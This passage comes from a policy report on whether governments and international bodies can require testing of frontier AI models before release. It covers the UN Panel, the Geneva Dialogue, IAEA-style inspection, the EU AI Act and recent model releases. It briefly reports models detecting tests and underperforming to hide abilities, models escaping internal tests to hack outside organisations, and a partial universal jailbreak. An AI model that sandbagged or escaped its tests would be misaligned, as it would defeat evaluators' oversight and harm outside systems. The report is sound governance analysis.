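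This understates what some government testers do, because Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own attacks on GPT-5.6's safeguards. But even the institute depends on the goodwill of developers and, since the White House's request in September, of the US government.

Access alone would not make tests reliable. The Panel describes several ways in which a good result can mislead:

- A model may have memorised the answers from its training data.
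- The test may be too easy to distinguish a very capable model from an even better one.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and perform worse than it could, which would hide a dangerous ability.
- An AI agent may behave differently once it has tools, a long task and other agents to deal with.

These problems matter for reviews that rely on a benchmark score, such as the one under Executive Order 14409. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score is weaker evidence that the model lacks it.

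The Panel sees partial remedies. Testers can give models realistic tasks instead of quiz questions, though such tests cost more to build. They can examine a model's internal activity for signs of deception, but for closed models they would need deeper access than developers usually give. They can also keep monitoring a model after release. The Panel adds that testers should evaluate the whole deployed system, including its tools and users, not only the model. A government that tests a model on its own 30 days before partners get it would miss part of that system.

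Its main example of dangerous cyber abilities is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. It found another flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

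The Panel concluded from this case that developers play a "decisive role" in safety decisions and that international governance has gaps. But its account of Mythos relies heavily on publications by Anthropic and Mozilla. The Panel can collect what companies disclose and compare it with other research, but it cannot run the model to verify those disclosures.

The Panel's view of open-weight models conflicts with the White House framework, which reportedly exempts them. The Panel rates a developer's ability to prevent misuse of such a model as "almost none", because other people can retrain it for malicious purposes. For closed models, it rates that ability as the highest available but "currently insufficient". It notes that other researchers consistently call for safety evaluations before anyone publishes a powerful open model, which is as close as the Panel comes to asking for a measure before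 release. It also describes large benefits from open models, especially for developers in poorer countries who adapt them to local needs.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence. However, the Panel did not always avoid recommendations. It wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action", and called a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists.

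Guterres could be more direct. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, according to UN News (2026). He did not say which measure they should adopt first.

### What the Geneva Dialogue produced

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

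The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser at OSTP. Tanner and colleagues report that her remarks stressed adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. Less than two weeks earlier, her office had helped persuade OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so the administration was willing to press an American company over a particular model even though it opposed a larger UN role in AI governance.

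The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This helps explain why the meeting did not focus on frontier models, even though Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had been in the news for weeks.

The most specific ideas about testing came in the session on safety on 7 July. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, spoke in favour of "controlled testing environments, and staged deployment" to find risks before a wide release, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. OpenAI was using much the same method that day for GPT-5.6, though Gill did not mention the model. He also suggested connecting countries' regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision, so that governments could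 run joint tests and share the results. Gill called his ideas practical guideposts, not "prescriptive recommendations".

Costa Rica, whose representative co-chaired the session, wanted states to agree on a few basics before the next Dialogue: common terms, comparable categories of risk, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and ways to evaluate models in many languages. Countries might later recognise each other's tests and audits, which would let a developer show the same results to several governments without repeating every test.

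Syed Ahmed of the technology company Infosys explained that even common terms are difficult because different rules define them differently. When Infosys tried to use AI to match the requirements of different rules and standards, it found that "transparency" in one international standard means being able to explain a model's output, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence, so a company could meet one requirement and fail the other. Governments that agree frontier models should be "tested" could also mean different things, since one might have in mind a test of hacking ability and another a check for bias.

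The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out four areas of emerging agreement that the Dialogue's co-chairs later listed. Participants agreed that AI holds both promise and risk, that divides between countries persist and need investment, that AI governance must protect human rights and especially children, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The list includes no request to test or delay a frontier model.

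Civil society groups asked the co-chairs to include "red lines", among them a prohibition on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The four areas of agreement do not include this prohibition. It would have little effect unless models were tested before release to find out whether they make such threats worse.

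### What the Secretary-General has asked for

Guterres made his most direct request about frontier AI when he opened the Dialogue. He told countries that the world needs "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). He did not propose a threshold, a deadline or a body to do the testing, or say whether a model that failed should stay off the market.

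Guterres had made a commercial case for shared tests in New Delhi in February. He said that if countries agree on how to test systems, a start-up in New Delhi could "scale globally with confidence because the benchmarks are shared", according to The Statesman's *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance* (2026). This argument may appeal to governments that worry more about being left behind than about cyberattacks.

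Guterres made a more precise request to companies, calling for an AI Child Safety Pledge covering "any system a child can reach". Under its first rule, no company should deploy such a system "without child-specific safety testing and independent oversight". The pledge also has rules against sexual images of children and on connecting children in distress with human help.

This is the clearest UN request for companies to act before deployment. It could cover frontier models, because teenagers use general-purpose chatbots. But a model could pass every child safety test and still be very good at breaking into computer systems. The pledge is also voluntary, and Guterres did not say who would provide the oversight or check that companies complied.

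He also wants a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and computing power, and more than 20 states have nominated centres for a capacity-building network. Capacity-building could eventually help with testing, since most countries cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves. He has asked major AI companies to disclose their systems' carbon, water and land footprint, and to run all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030.

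### The Security Council

The Security Council can bind member states when it acts on threats to peace, but it has used its meetings on AI for discussion. The first formal meeting was in July 2023. At a high-level debate on 24 September 2025, Guterres urged the Council to keep humans in control of the use of force and repeated his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Neither proposal addresses how companies release AI models.

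Michael Kratsios, the OSTP director, spoke for the United States at that debate and rejected any effort by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". As a permanent member of the Council, the United States can veto its decisions, so the Council is unlikely to order restrictions on American models while the US government holds this view. There is no public record of the Council asking in 2025 or 2026 for a safety measure before a model's release.

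### Does shared evidence make up for the lack of power?

Supporters of the UN's work think governments need a common account of the risks before they can agree on rules. Most countries have no equivalent of CAISI or the British institute, and they learn about frontier models largely from the companies selling them. The Panel gives all of them the same assessment, from scientists whom no single government chose. Bengio calls it "a rigorous, shared scientific foundation" in a statement issued with the findings (United Nations, 2026).

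Climate policy offers a precedent. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, another UN scientific body, published its first assessment in 1990, and governments agreed on a climate convention two years later. Emissions still rose for decades, which shows the limits of what evidence can achieve.

The Commerce Department's unexplained order against Anthropic gave other countries another reason to want their own source of information, because they cannot judge whether a model should worry them too if they don't know why Washington restricted it. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among policy specialists in July, where speakers said many US partners wanted reassurance about their access to American models.

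The Panel cannot fully meet that need, because it works from existing research. CAISI does not publish its tests of unreleased American models. If the British institute also gets models later, the Panel will have less independent evidence to assess. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues also argued in *Tech Policy Press* that the preliminary report does not establish the Panel's independence. Dignum had moderated a discussion at the Dialogue the day before.

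Critics say the UN process has no power over anyone. UNA Boulder, a local association of UN supporters in Colorado, calls Guterres's Geneva speech "morally serious" in *Guterres Wants to Govern AI* (2026) but asks whether the UN has the leverage to act on it. Some participants in the July discussion found the Dialogue abstract and noted that the Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres, the most prominent supporter of these proposals, leaves office at the end of 2026.

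The process is also slow compared with the technology. The Panel's preliminary findings came 21 months after governments promised to create it, and its first full report is due in 2027. The Panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. In the invented example, Larch would release Heron to the public on 29 March 2027, before the second Dialogue meets, and no UN text would require it to tell anyone.

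This is a strong objection to relying on the UN for decisions about particular models, but a weaker one to using it to agree on methods. A shared definition of an incident, or a sound way to detect when a model is hiding its abilities, could remain useful for several generations of models. One participant in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra conductor, coordinating existing institutions.

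So far, the UN has produced many general statements about safe AI and few methods that a tester could use. Costa Rica's list of basics for May 2027 is modest enough for governments to finish without a treaty or a new agency. If governments arrive in New York without even a common definition of an AI incident, it will be harder to argue that the Dialogue is a step toward anything stronger.

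## Could an international body require tests before a model is released?

No UN body can order a developer to test a model. One could gain that power through a Security Council decision or a treaty, but it would need American consent to reach most frontier developers. The European Union (EU) can make laws that apply directly to companies, because its 27 member states have given it that power. One of those laws requires developers of the most advanced models to test them.

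### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter requires members to follow the General Assembly's decisions on a few internal matters, such as their share of the UN budget, but not its recommendations on AI. Even if all 193 members voted for compulsory testing, the vote would not legally require developers to test their models.

The Security Council's decisions bind UN members, but the Council can impose sanctions or similar measures only after determining that there is a threat to peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine of its 15 members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision.

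The Council has used this power before to make states pass laws. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups. The Council could in principle likewise order states to require tests before release for AI models that help people make such weapons. National legislatures would still have to write the rules, choose a tester and set penalties. Many states took years to carry out resolution 1540, and some have still not done so fully.

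Governments disagree about whether the UN Security Council should govern AI at all. At the Council's September 2025 debate, some members wanted central governance and others wanted to leave AI to national rules, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, says that some of the most powerful states are changing their views and that the United States is taking a different tone than before.

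A treaty avoids the veto but binds only the states that ratify it, and in the United States that normally takes the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature. It requires governments to have AI systems tested before their first use "where appropriate". The Biden administration signed it, but a signature alone does not oblige a country to carry out a treaty. Each government decides when a test is appropriate, and the treaty provides no international inspectors.

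### How nuclear inspection works

People who want an international regulator for AI often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors get their authority from treaties. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and to accept inspection, and each then signs a detailed agreement with the agency.

The state declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors measure the material, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal undeclared work. They then compare their measurements with the state's records. The agency counts eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the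 Council imposed sanctions that December.

The nuclear inspection system has failed at times. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visited its declared sites, and the agency later sought wider access in all countries. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb three years later.

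An inspectorate for frontier AI would start with much less:

| What inspectors need | Nuclear material | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A right to inspect | A treaty and an agreement with each state | No worldwide treaty; the EU can demand access to models |
| Declared sites | States list their facilities and material | No worldwide list of data centres or training runs |
| Something to measure | Kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium | Computing power, as a rough guide |
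| Consequences | A report to the Security Council and possible sanctions | None worldwide; fines and market restrictions in the EU |

Computing power is the usual candidate for measurement because developers need a great many advanced AI chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make. The threshold in Biden's revoked order was 10²⁶ operations. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second might reach 40% of that speed in practice. At that rate, training a model at the threshold would take one chip about 2.9 million days, or 30,000 chips about 97 days. If inspectors had a reliable register of chips, they could notice a cluster of that size before the model existed.

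Inspectors could not easily tell what a computing cluster was doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. They would need the developer's records and a way to detect false ones. Researchers have proposed chips that keep tamper-resistant logs, which would help if governments could agree on a design and trust the manufacturer.

The threshold would also go out of date. If a better training method needed a tenth of the computation, 3,000 chips could do the same work in 97 days. The amount of plutonium in a bomb changes far less. A developer can make a finished model more dangerous by giving it better tools, which takes hardly any computation. Inspectors could therefore use measurements of computing power to decide which developers to visit, but someone would still have to test the model.

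The comparison has two other limits. IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons, while national regulators decide whether a reactor is safe to start. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA might verify that Larch, the invented developer, had declared its training run, but leave the US government to decide whether Larch could release its model Heron. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also doesn't oblige the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept full inspection. An AI agency could not likewise begin with the countries that lack the technology, because most of the models worth inspecting come from the United States and China.

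### Proposals for an agency or agreed prohibitions

In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies deploy the resulting systems. A year later, the UN's advisory body considered a new agency but did not recommend creating one yet.

An international agency could also supervise governments' testing without testing any models itself. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its own airlines, and other states can refuse flights from countries with poor oversight. Under a similar system for AI, the US government would test Heron, an international body would check that the tests were sound, and countries could ban models from countries with poor testing. This would require fewer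 international experts and would not give other countries access to unreleased models, but the US government would have to let outsiders examine testing that it now keeps mostly secret.

Others want governments to start with prohibitions. On 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly's annual session, a campaign called the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked for international "do-not-cross" limits on AI. More than 200 prominent people and over 50 organisations backed the call. The campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), warned of engineered pandemics, large-scale disinformation and other dangers.

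The Global Call for AI Red Lines asks for limits that are "clear and verifiable", with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The limits should build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and hold all advanced developers to the same thresholds. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* describes how a technical body, perhaps modelled on the IAEA, might enforce them through standard checks across companies and countries. With less than a month left before the deadline, governments do not appear close to agreeing on such limits.

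A red line leads to testing before release only if someone has to show that a model does not cross it. If governments prohibited models that give an untrained person substantial help in making a biological weapon, Larch would have to test Heron for this before release, and governments would have to agree on how much help is "substantial". A prohibition on a particular use, such as mass surveillance, could apply without any test of the model.

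An AI treaty could define the harm it aims to prevent and let experts update the tests. This might answer the objection that any limit in a treaty will be too vague to enforce or so precise that it soon becomes outdated. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly prohibits toxic chemicals according to their purpose, so it covers new ones automatically, and it has a technical organisation that inspects private chemical plants. But a chemist can usually identify a substance with confidence, while a model may perform badly because it detects that it is being tested.

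Cheating is a harder problem. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and ran a vast secret weapons programme anyway. A rule requiring tests before public release would be easier to police, because a company cannot secretly sell a model to millions of people. Foreign experts could test the model once it was on sale and show that the required tests had been poor or missing, though this would be too late to prevent its release. The rule would be much less effective for a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

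Inspection also puts valuable secrets at risk. In 2001, the United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspectors might learn companies' confidential information. American developers would have at least as much reason to worry about foreign officials handling an unreleased model. National testers could test the models instead and share their results, which is close to what Costa Rica suggested at the UN's Geneva Dialogue. But other governments would then have to trust testers they could not check.

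### The American refusal

OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States "totally" rejected central control of AI by international bodies, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He also objected to the reasons for global rules. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that he called existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future) an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". As an alternative to global governance, he told other governments that the United States would make its own AI the world's benchmark and help partners build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American infrastructure.

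Kratsios repeated the refusal in February 2026 at an AI summit in New Delhi, shortly before governments were due to issue a joint statement. Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that he warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control".

Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* welcomed the Security Council speech as a respectful but firm message that the UN would not dictate American policy. Supporters can also argue that a UN regulator would give China and Russia a say over American companies. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* criticised the administration for rejecting the whole idea of global governance. Axios (2025) warned that the United States might be outside any global agreement on how to deal with an AI disaster.

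The refusal allows some kinds of cooperation. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system.

### Talks with China

During a state visit by China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The purpose is to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to the White House statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They will also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to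 set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The incident channel could be useful even before a model's release. If Heron escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that this was an accident, not an American attack. But the published agreement does not require either country to test a model, delay a release or admit inspectors. Analysts who spoke to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought the two countries share a risk from AI but will keep competing over the technology.

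The White House expected the next exchange by November. Neither government appears to have published any results from it.

The agreement is a change from Kratsios's dismissal of large-scale risks a year earlier, but it is consistent with his objection to central control. The two governments are talking without a UN body, and either can end the talks. If they agreed on limits for frontier models, those limits would cover most of the leading developers without waiting for 191 other states.

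### The Seoul and Hiroshima commitments

Governments have had more success getting developers to make promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to publish thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. These commitments go further than the White House Accord, which contains no promise to hold back a model. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have crossed them.

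The G7 group of wealthy democracies published its Hiroshima Process code of conduct in October 2023, asking developers to find and reduce risks before and during deployment, including through red teaming. Since 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has collected companies' reports on how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round. The OECD publishes the reports but does not audit them.

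Both schemes remain voluntary, and neither has a penalty for companies that break their commitments. The schemes have still given regulators some ideas to draw on, since much of what the companies promised in Seoul resembles what EU law now requires of them.

### What the European Union requires

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American developer that wants European customers must therefore comply, even though the US government never agreed to the law.

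Under the EU's AI Act, all developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", have further duties. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The systemic risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

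artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists the extra duties. Developers must:

- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing (the Act's term for red teaming);
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from the model's development;
- report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

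Developers must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. Most of the relevant companies have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The code calls for them to write a safety report on each such model before putting it on the market.

Under the Act, developers of general-purpose models run the tests themselves or hire someone to do so, and can then launch without a licence or the Commission's approval. The law is therefore stricter than Trump's voluntary framework but weaker than the MONITOR Act, the US Senate bill that would require approval before release.

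Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties through the AI Office. It can demand information and, if that is not enough, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from the Act's 60-member scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's. *Article 92* of the Act lets the Commission request access to the model and its source code, and appoint independent experts.

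If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission can tell the developer to reduce the risk. Article 93 of the Act also lets it ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Act calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a company that ignores one. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

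The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers only if those fail.

The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, suggests how fast enforcement might move. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, within months of gaining similar powers under that law in 2023, but fined nobody in the first year. It fined X in December 2025. Several generations of AI models could appear in that time.

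In the invented example, Larch would have to tell the Commission about Heron during its development, test the model and reduce its risks before selling it in Europe on 29 March. If testers found on 24 February that Heron could break into a power company's network, the AI Office would have less than five weeks to investigate. Article 93 requires an evaluation only before the Commission orders Larch to reduce the risk, so the Commission might be able to restrict sales sooner. But Larch could launch Heron only outside Europe, and the Commission could do little about that.

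### Does the AI Act cover a model still in testing?

The Commission's first major case concerns models that hacked outside organisations while OpenAI and Anthropic were testing them internally. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the case raises the question of whether the Act covers such escapes.

Article 2 of the Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in "real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The escaped models reached real systems, but that definition does not clearly cover an accident. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research or prototyping before their release.

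The Commission told Soares (2026) that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires developers to deal with risks that come from a model's development, which they cannot do if their duties begin only at release.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product law, with rules that depend on when a company puts something on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, is more confident that the powers exist, but thinks the AI Office needs more political backing, money and expertise to use them.

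The Act may also apply to models that a company uses only internally. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, argues that the Act generally applies once a company starts using its own model, unless the model is solely for scientific research, but not to experiments before that use. It acknowledges some uncertainty about general-purpose models, because the Act refers to "placing" them on the market but not to putting them into service. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, some internal uses count, such as those essential to a product the company sells to others. A model that writes code for Larch's paid service might therefore fall under the Act before Larch sold the model itself.

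The Commission's reading makes better sense as safety policy, because a model can do harm during a test whether or not anyone later sells it. But the exclusion in Article 2 is explicit, and a court may find it hard to set aside. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that a company had failed to assess the risks of a model it later released in Europe than if the company had abandoned the model after an accident.

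Officials have pressed ahead anyway. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a report the Act required on another escape, in May. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

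*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies. If the Commission fines either company, that company can appeal to the EU's courts, which would then have to decide whether the Act's duties begin before a model's release.

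## How has government review changed developers' release plans?

Since June 2026, government review has changed who gets the most capable models first, but it has not clearly made the public wait longer for them. Some restrictions that now look like government policy began as developers' own decisions.

### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave selected organisations access so they could fix their software before attackers had a model as capable. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the access programme began with 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

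Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In one test, it combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Anthropic had discussed these abilities with US officials, but it presented the limited release as its own decision.

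Outside evidence supports part of Anthropic's account. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The group combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend.

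The advance in finding flaws is harder to measure. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used data-transfer program whose maintainers had reportedly already scanned the code with several AI tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this work is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. That still saves time for the people who check each report.

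Britain's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated 32-step attack that it later used to test GPT-5.6. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended company.

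These results made a limited release reasonable, but Anthropic, which had imposed the limit, could also decide when to end it. On 2 June, it wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general access to such abilities. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that it judged "robust enough". Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, which may explain some of the change. But it acknowledged at launch that the British institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test.

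### Releases since June

The table measures the delay between a model's limited launch and its general release. It leaves out private trials, which both Anthropic and OpenAI arrange with some customers beforehand.

| Model | US government access before launch | First users at launch | General release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Tested the safeguards in the preceding weeks | General public | 9 June; offline from 12 June to 1 July | None at launch; 19 days offline |
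| GPT-5.6 | For about a month | About 20 partners, from 26 June | 9 July | 13 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Unknown | General public | 1 September | None |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Unknown | Selected US organisations, from 1 September | None | Does not apply |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown; phased launch from 3 September | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Unknown | General public | 9 November | None |
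| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unknown | Approved cyber and biomedical organisations | None | Does not apply |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unknown | Paying customers and developers | 17 November | None |
| Gemini 4 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the September dates for Anthropic's models, and eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) adds that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes that model's phased launch. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) are the sources for the November models.

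GPT-5.6 is the only model in the table whose preview the government is known to have requested. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default. Its objection may have had some effect, since GPT-6.2 reached ChatGPT Work, the Codex coding tool and outside developers on the same day.

Officials may have reviewed a model even if its release was not delayed. In September, a senior US official described American review before foreign testing as the policy for "every new frontier model", Stan reported. If officials reviewed the autumn models, they did so before launch, when outsiders could not see whether a company was waiting for officials.

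Any wait for government review has not obviously slowed the leading developers. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 56 days after the general release of GPT-5.6, and released GPT-6.2 another 75 days later. A government review of up to 30 days fits within these gaps, especially if it runs alongside the company's own tests. It is impossible to know whether the companies would have released these models sooner without it.

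### Which changes did the government cause?

By June 2026, Anthropic had already worked with the US government on testing models before release for nearly two years. More offices are now involved. Anthropic lists OSTP, ONCD, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and national security agencies among those it dealt with while the administration developed the approach in Executive Order 14409. After the June directive, it also promised that its technical staff would help officials during their tests. The government deserves much of the credit for this closer cooperation, although Anthropic had offered in April to help officials assess AI risks.

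Developers were already using staged release. More than two weeks before the GPT-5.6 preview, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave only vetted researchers, government partners and corporate partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models. Companies also stage launches for commercial reasons. Anthropic planned to remove Fable 5 from its ordinary subscriptions two weeks after launch because it expected more demand than its computers could handle. The phased launch of GPT-6 Astra is therefore weak evidence of government pressure.

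Since June, Anthropic has moved from staging access over time to offering each new model in two versions, Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted organisations. This largely follows a plan it announced in April to develop better safeguards and let security professionals apply for exemptions. On 6 October it expanded the exemption scheme to three levels of access, as Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes. Its publicly available models block most cyber work, so defenders who need more have to apply.

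The preference for American customers is the change most clearly due to the government. On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, and planned to add others in the United States and abroad. After the export order, it could restore Mythos 5 only to organisations that the Commerce Department had approved. Mythos 5.1 also went to American organisations first. Nothing in Anthropic's earlier plans suggested it wanted to leave out foreign partners.

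Foreign Glasswing members may not have had to wait long for Mythos 5.1. The October scheme included the model, and Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into one of the scheme's levels. If foreign members got the model on the same terms, they received it five weeks after the first Americans. On 30 November, Anthropic also made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector security teams through Amazon's GovCloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

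The government almost certainly prompted the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July. But Anthropic had already decided on most of the model's protections, including a rule to keep all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened GPT-6.2's cyber safeguards in November and acknowledged that they may interfere with some vulnerability research. It is not publicly known whether officials asked for the change.

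### Accidents before release

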